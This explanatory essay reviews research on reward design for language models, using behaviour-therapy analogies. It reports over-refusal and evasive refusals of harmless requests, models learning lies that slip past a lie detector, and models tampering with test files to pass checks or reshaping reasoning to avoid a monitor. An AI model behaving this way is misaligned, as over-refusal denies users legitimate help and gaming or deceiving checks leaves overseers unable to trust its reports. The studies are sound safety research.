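*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case in which the AI company Anthropic trained a chat assistant on human judgments of helpfulness and harmfulness. For the helpfulness data, Anthropic asked workers to hold ordinary conversations with a model and pick the better of two replies at each turn. For the harmlessness data, it asked workers to provoke the model and pick the *more harmful* reply. A second model learned to predict these choices, and its scores became the assistant's reward.

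Many early versions of Bai and colleagues' assistant gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. A model can probably get a very good harmlessness score just by recognizing harmful requests and replying with something like "I can't answer that", which takes less skill than being helpful.

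In this training, evasion was the "other behavior" that got rewarded. Workers identified replies the assistant should avoid, but after the first turn of a conversation they never identified good replies to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues wanted the assistant to explain what was wrong with a request and perhaps talk the person out of it. They partly solved the problem by including more requests for ordinary help in the training, much as a therapist might add DRA to DRO. They also planned to have workers pick the best reply instead of the worst.

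An evasive reply earned a good score nearly every time someone made a harmful request, so the reinforcement of evasion was not accidental in Skinner's sense.

Later in 2022, Anthropic tried a different remedy in *Constitutional AI*. Researchers had a model criticize and rewrite its own harmful replies, then trained it to imitate the rewrites. Another model then compared pairs of replies using 16 written principles, and its choices replaced the workers' judgments of harmlessness. The resulting assistant was almost never evasive and usually explained its objections.

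When the researchers trained this assistant for too long, however, it developed another habit, adding stock reassurance to most of its replies to provocative questions. When one user asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, it called the user "valid, valued, and cared for." The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help, though they judged this only by reading samples.

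*Constitutional AI* also shows how much the definition of harm can affect harmlessness ratings. When the researchers compared assistants, they told workers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Under this instruction, the older kind of assistant's harmlessness rating fell during the later stages of its training. The researchers suspect that it was becoming more evasive. Under the original instruction, that change would probably have counted as progress.

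### How often current models refuse harmless requests

Researchers call refusing a harmless request *over-refusal*. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, measured it in August 2026 by sending 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Jordan counted a reply as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed. On the older over-refusal tests, the models had little room left to improve. Jordan then sent each refused prompt four more times, except the clearly harmful ones. Each model refused between 9 and 144 prompts on some tries but not on others, so a model's response to a borderline request can depend partly on chance.

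The low rates on older tests may partly reflect training on similar prompts. The provider also runs a separate filter that blocks some requests before they reach the model. Jordan counted those blocks separately, which matters here because a filter's mistakes are not evidence of how training affected the model.

Over-refusal can make a model look safer than it is. An agent that refused everything would resist every attack, just as a boy who slept all day would never hit anyone. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026) tested whether attackers could trick AI agents into harmful actions, and also gave seven models 84 tasks that a check had confirmed were legitimate. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded only 7.1 percent of the time, but the model also refused 32.1 percent of the legitimate tasks. For MiniMax-M3, the attack success rate was 14.3 percent and the refusal rate was 51.2 percent.

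A model's refusal rate also depends on what came earlier in the conversation. Jordan wrote 60 questions that each asked for a negative opinion about a class of institutions. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3 percent of the time when asked directly, but only 10.8 percent of the time after it had answered a neutral factual question on the same topic. It answered 65.8 percent of the time after it had refused a more extreme version of the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer rate fell after such a refusal, from 24.7 to 1.7 percent. These rates are not typical, because Jordan chose questions that Opus 5 sometimes refused, but they show that testing with isolated prompts can miss large changes in how often a model refuses.

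These measurements show that the problem Anthropic described in 2022 persists, but because nobody varied the training, they don't show that rewarding harmlessness caused the refusals.

In the last experiment, Jordan took 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, that models had refused, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models no longer refused in 263 cases. This suggests that an acceptable answer on the same topic was nearly always available, and that a model that simply refuses will not find it.

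### Scoring what the answer does

OpenAI tried to reward such answers. Its earlier models learned to comply or refuse depending mainly on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example in which the o3 model refused a question about igniting fireworks material but fully answered a reworded version that asked for the same information.

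Their alternative, *safe-completion* training, scores the reply itself. One grader rates its safety from 0 to 1 and another rates its helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the reward is the two scores multiplied together:

reward = safety × helpfulness

A reply can count as helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a clear explanation and a safer alternative. The next table gives the writer's own scores for a request that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

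| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward for absence of harm | Safe-completion reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| General answer without dangerous detail | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Full answer with dangerous detail | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A reward for the absence of unwanted output is the same for the first three replies, so a model may settle on whichever is easiest. The safe-completion reward favors the general answer, so it is closer to a combination of DRO and DRA than to DRO alone.

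Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their training, then tested both on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with an unclear purpose and about as safe on the rest, though it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Its safe replies to malicious requests were more helpful, by over a point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from how the scale is defined, since a bare refusal gets the lowest score.

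Human reviewers provide a better check because they did not see OpenAI's safety policy. On requests related to wrongdoing, they rated 90 percent of the safe-completion version's replies as safe, compared with 87 percent for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the other reply in 30 percent.

The unsafe replies that remained tended to be less dangerous. Yuan and colleagues also compared GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, with o3 on 620 biology prompts. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies, 14.7 percent carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so this difference can't be attributed to the training alone.

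The method still depends on its safety grader. If the grader mistakenly gave the full answer in the table a safety score of 1, that answer would earn 0.9, more than any of the safe ones. Random mistakes would do little damage, because such answers would earn more on average than the general answer only if the grader missed more than three-quarters of them. But if it consistently missed one kind of dangerous answer, that kind would earn the highest reward.

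*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's decision to refuse but steers the wording of the refusal toward explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Habits that grew under random rewards

Rewarding a model at random during training is roughly equivalent to noncontingent reinforcement. By the calculation for three behaviors, random rewards should cancel out and leave the model unchanged on average. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards sometimes do not cancel out.

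Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized for mathematics, with five different rewards. Before this training, the model correctly answered 49.4 percent of a standard set of 500 problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model itself gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
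| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The researchers traced much of this improvement to the model's existing habit of writing computer programs as part of its reasoning, although it could not run them. It did this in 65 percent of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the others. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually reached 95.6 percent.

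By a rough calculation, the shift toward code would have raised overall accuracy by 10 points, to about 59 percent, if each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before. That is about half of the actual gain, so other changes must have contributed. Shao and colleagues mention that the model also repeated itself less.

They attribute the habit's growth to *clipping*, a limit in the training software on how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20 percent in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08 and a lower limit of 0.72. No probability can exceed 1, so only the lower limit can affect this token. For a token with a probability of 0.1, both limits can apply. Random rewards push every token up and down equally often, but clipping blocks more decreases than increases for common tokens, so they become more common.

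The simple update formula predicts no change because it leaves out clipping. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer led to reliable improvement, and separate runs got better or worse by chance. When they gave every answer a reward of zero, nothing changed, as the formula predicts.

The result looks like Skinner's accidental reinforcement, since a behavior spread although no rule required it, but the cause is different. Skinner's pigeons supposedly repeated whatever they did just before the food came, whereas clipping favors common behavior regardless of which answers earn rewards.

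Other models, such as Llama and OLMo, mostly gained little from random or wrong rewards and sometimes got worse. Most of them never wrote code, so the rewards could not make that habit more common. Smaller models also benefited less, perhaps because they had learned fewer useful habits beforehand.

Critics have questioned how much the Qwen model learned. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that studies like this one should compare the trained model's score with the best score the untrained model can reach through prompting alone. The objection is reasonable because Shao and colleagues themselves found that the model's starting score varied greatly with the prompt, and that even meaningless placeholder text could raise it.

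The test problems may also have been in the model's training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of the problems when given only the first 60 percent of each, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the misleading rewards led the model to retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning.

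The role of clipping is also disputed. Shao and colleagues left the mechanism open in their original abstract, but their February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation. *Checking the Checkers*, however, cites a study that found the effect of clipping too small to teach a model anything and saw gains in models outside the Qwen family. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are.

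*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile some of these results. The researchers took copies of a model from successive points in its initial training and trained each one further with random or correct rewards. Early copies barely improved with either. Later copies improved with correct rewards, and some runs on copies from the middle of initial training also reached high accuracy with random rewards. Random rewards may therefore help only a model that already has a skill but does not use it consistently.

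The change in the model's behavior is more relevant to DRO than the cause of the higher test scores. The share of answers containing code rose whether or not the model had memorized the problems.

### Rewarding the absence of one habit

One experiment in *Spurious Rewards* is closer to DRO than anything else described here. Shao and colleagues rewarded any answer that was in the requested format and did not contain the word "python," whether or not it was correct. Code was the response to be reduced, and the model could earn the reward by reasoning in any other way.

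Adding a ban on code to the format reward had opposite effects on two models. The format reward alone had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy, and adding the ban removed that gain. For OLMo2-7B-SFT, the format reward alone had lowered accuracy, and adding the ban raised it by 8.9 points.

The Qwen model was worse at mathematics without code, but the OLMo model appears to have been better. OLMo wrote code in 98 percent of its answers and got only 21 percent of those right, compared with 40 percent of the rest. The 40 percent figure is very uncertain because it comes from only about ten problems, but the model's improvement after training also suggests that it reasoned better in words than in code.

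This is good evidence that the value of rewarding a model for not doing something depends on what it would do instead. The experiment is a limited test of DRO because writing code is not misbehavior, the reward also required a particular format, and training lasted only about 60 steps.

The Qwen model also kept some of its gains when the researchers combined the ban with the reward for a particular wrong answer. They suggest this training may have encouraged other useful behavior, such as less repetition. Several behaviors can increase when one is removed, so a researcher who measured only code would not know which had increased.

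### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a lie detector that makes mistakes. They created about 65,000 conversations in which a model has some background information and a user asks about it. In one, an app has shown unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each conversation came with a truthful reply and a lie, defined as a reply that directly contradicts the background information.

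The detector read the numbers the model computes internally while processing a reply. A truthful reply was worth 1, a lie the detector caught was worth −1, and a lie it missed was worth 2. The bonus for missed lies represents a reviewer who prefers the lie without knowing it is one. The scheme therefore resembles the case in which undetected cheating earns extra reward, and is far from a pure reward for absence.

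If the detector caught a share *d* of all lies at random, the average lie would earn:

2(1 − *d*) − *d* = 2 − 3*d*

This is less than the 1 point for telling the truth whenever *d* is above one-third. A detector that caught half of all lies at random would therefore make honesty the better policy.

Cundy and Gleave first used a method in which the model writes its own replies during training and learns from their scores. When the detector caught less than about 70 percent of the lies in the original data, the trained model lied in response to the great majority of questions. At exactly 70 percent, an average lie from that data would have scored −0.1. The model could gain from lying only because its own lies were no longer average, and almost all of them passed the detector used in training.

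This supports the distinction between random misses and blind spots. In the computer versions of DRO, the procedure often still worked on students at 60 percent fidelity, but every click had the same chance of earning a point by mistake. The lie detector missed some lies more often than others, and the model learned to tell those lies.

A more sensitive detector made the same method work. The trained model lied 8 percent of the time when the detector caught 95 percent of lies, and 93 percent of the time when the detector caught 57 percent. The honest model's replies also got detector scores much like those of truthful replies in the original data. The drop in lying was probably real, because an AI judge that did not use the detector classified the replies, and it agreed with human labels 91 percent of the time.

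The training method also mattered. With a method that learns from a fixed set of paired replies, the model lied less than 25 percent of the time at realistic detector accuracies. The model generated no new lies during training, so it had little chance to learn which ones would get past the detector.

The third factor was closeness to the starting model. When the detector caught about 70 percent of lies, a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced lying to almost zero, but with a weak penalty about 90 percent of replies were undetected lies. The strength of the penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90 percent of lies. A strong penalty could keep the model honest only because the starting model was already fairly honest, and Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models could use a penalty this strong.

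Cundy and Gleave trained a separate reward model to predict which replies would score well, and used its predictions, rather than the detector's output, as the reward. They also found that with a more accurate reward model, the trained model generally lied more at the same detector accuracy, presumably because the reward model was better at predicting which lies would go undetected.

They recommend keeping a second detector out of training and using it only to check the result. In the clinic, observers behind a one-way mirror served the same purpose. The original detector may still be useful afterward. Many of the lies that passed still looked more suspicious than truthful replies, so a stricter threshold would have caught them, though it would also have raised more false alarms.

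Cundy and Gleave also describe earlier work in which researchers penalized reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, and the model's reasoning changed so that it no longer set off the monitor.

The 70 percent figure is not a general safety threshold, because these results come from one set of conversations and from models with at most 8 billion parameters. A larger model might learn from fewer undetected lies, but detectors of this kind tend to work better on larger models.

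### When passing the test is not the same as solving the task

Researchers can measure misconduct more reliably when the right answer is easy to check independently. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a number puzzle and a program that tested the solution. A model could earn its reward by solving the puzzle or by altering the files so that a wrong solution passed. The researchers also checked the arithmetic against the original puzzle, but this check did not affect the reward. They counted any answer that passed the test but failed this check as cheating, regardless of how the model had cheated.

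Of eight models trained on the flawed test, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles, even though cheating would have earned the same reward.

The researchers then had models imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model before the reward training. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the cheats, which made up about 1.2 percent. The models still hardly ever cheated at first, but during the reward training several learned to cheat within 100 steps, and one ended up cheating on 96.3 percent of puzzles. A Llama model of similar size stayed close to zero.

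A behavior can therefore take over even if it starts out rare. Cheating was very rare at first, but it worked on puzzles the model could not solve. This fits the calculation in which honest repairs pass only 40 percent of the time and undetected cheating always passes.

The examples seem to have influenced how the models cheated as well as how often. The model that cheated most, which had imitated the solutions, almost always tampered with the test. One of the two models that learned to cheat without any examples always changed the puzzle instead.

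In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) also found that a model's initial rate of cheating does not determine when cheating takes over. The timing varied widely between training setups and even between repeated runs of the same setup, so one run without cheating is weak evidence that a method is safe.

Khalifa and colleagues also explored remedies, including penalties for cheating and changes to the instructions. Their puzzles are good for testing a penalty because the separate check of the arithmetic would still count any form of cheating the penalty missed.

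Deng and colleagues warn that intervening during training can encourage a model to hide its cheating. They propose choosing a safer training plan in advance instead. They built a simulator that learns from a few small training runs and predicts when cheating will become dominant in a larger one. When they used it to reorder the same set of training tasks, training ran 96.6 percent longer before cheating became dominant.

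*Checking the Checkers* suggests that the outcome in studies like these depends on whether the test's errors follow a pattern, whether the model can find them, and how much reward the model can earn honestly. A developer can increase the reward available for honest work by starting with tasks that the model has a fair chance of solving, much as a therapist starts with an interval short enough for the boy to earn his first tokens.

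### Adding a penalty for each new habit

A therapist who sees a boy scream instead of hitting can add screaming to the list of target behaviors. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automated this step for two tasks that have no single right answer, counseling and story writing. The main reward came from a model that had learned which replies people prefer. Every five training steps, another AI model checked a sample of replies for suspicious habits that seemed to earn high scores, and could write a penalty for one of them. A reply then lost half a point for each listed habit it contained.

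After training on the preference score alone, without the penalties, about 60 percent of the counseling replies began with "Okay," and almost every story contained the word "galactic," whatever the prompt asked for. The preference score kept rising during training while scores on separate tests of quality fell.

Quality held up much better with the penalties. Late in training, the average score on a separate counseling test was 3.84 with penalties and 3.39 without. On a separate writing test, the averages were 60.8 and 56. Both models trained with penalties also beat the best score the models trained without them reached at any point, so stopping the ordinary training earlier would not have done as well.

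The unwanted habits also became less common. Counseling replies contained more than four of the listed habits on average without penalties and fewer than two with them. This comparison covers only listed habits, and the model trained with penalties could have had others. The separate quality tests are better evidence that it had not simply replaced old bad habits with new ones.

New habits kept appearing. In the counseling task, the system wrote 20 penalties over 200 training steps, or about one for every two opportunities. Some rare habits vanished within a few steps, but the most common ones persisted at low rates. Replies beginning with "Okay" spread as they had in training without penalties, until the system added a penalty that explicitly covered them.
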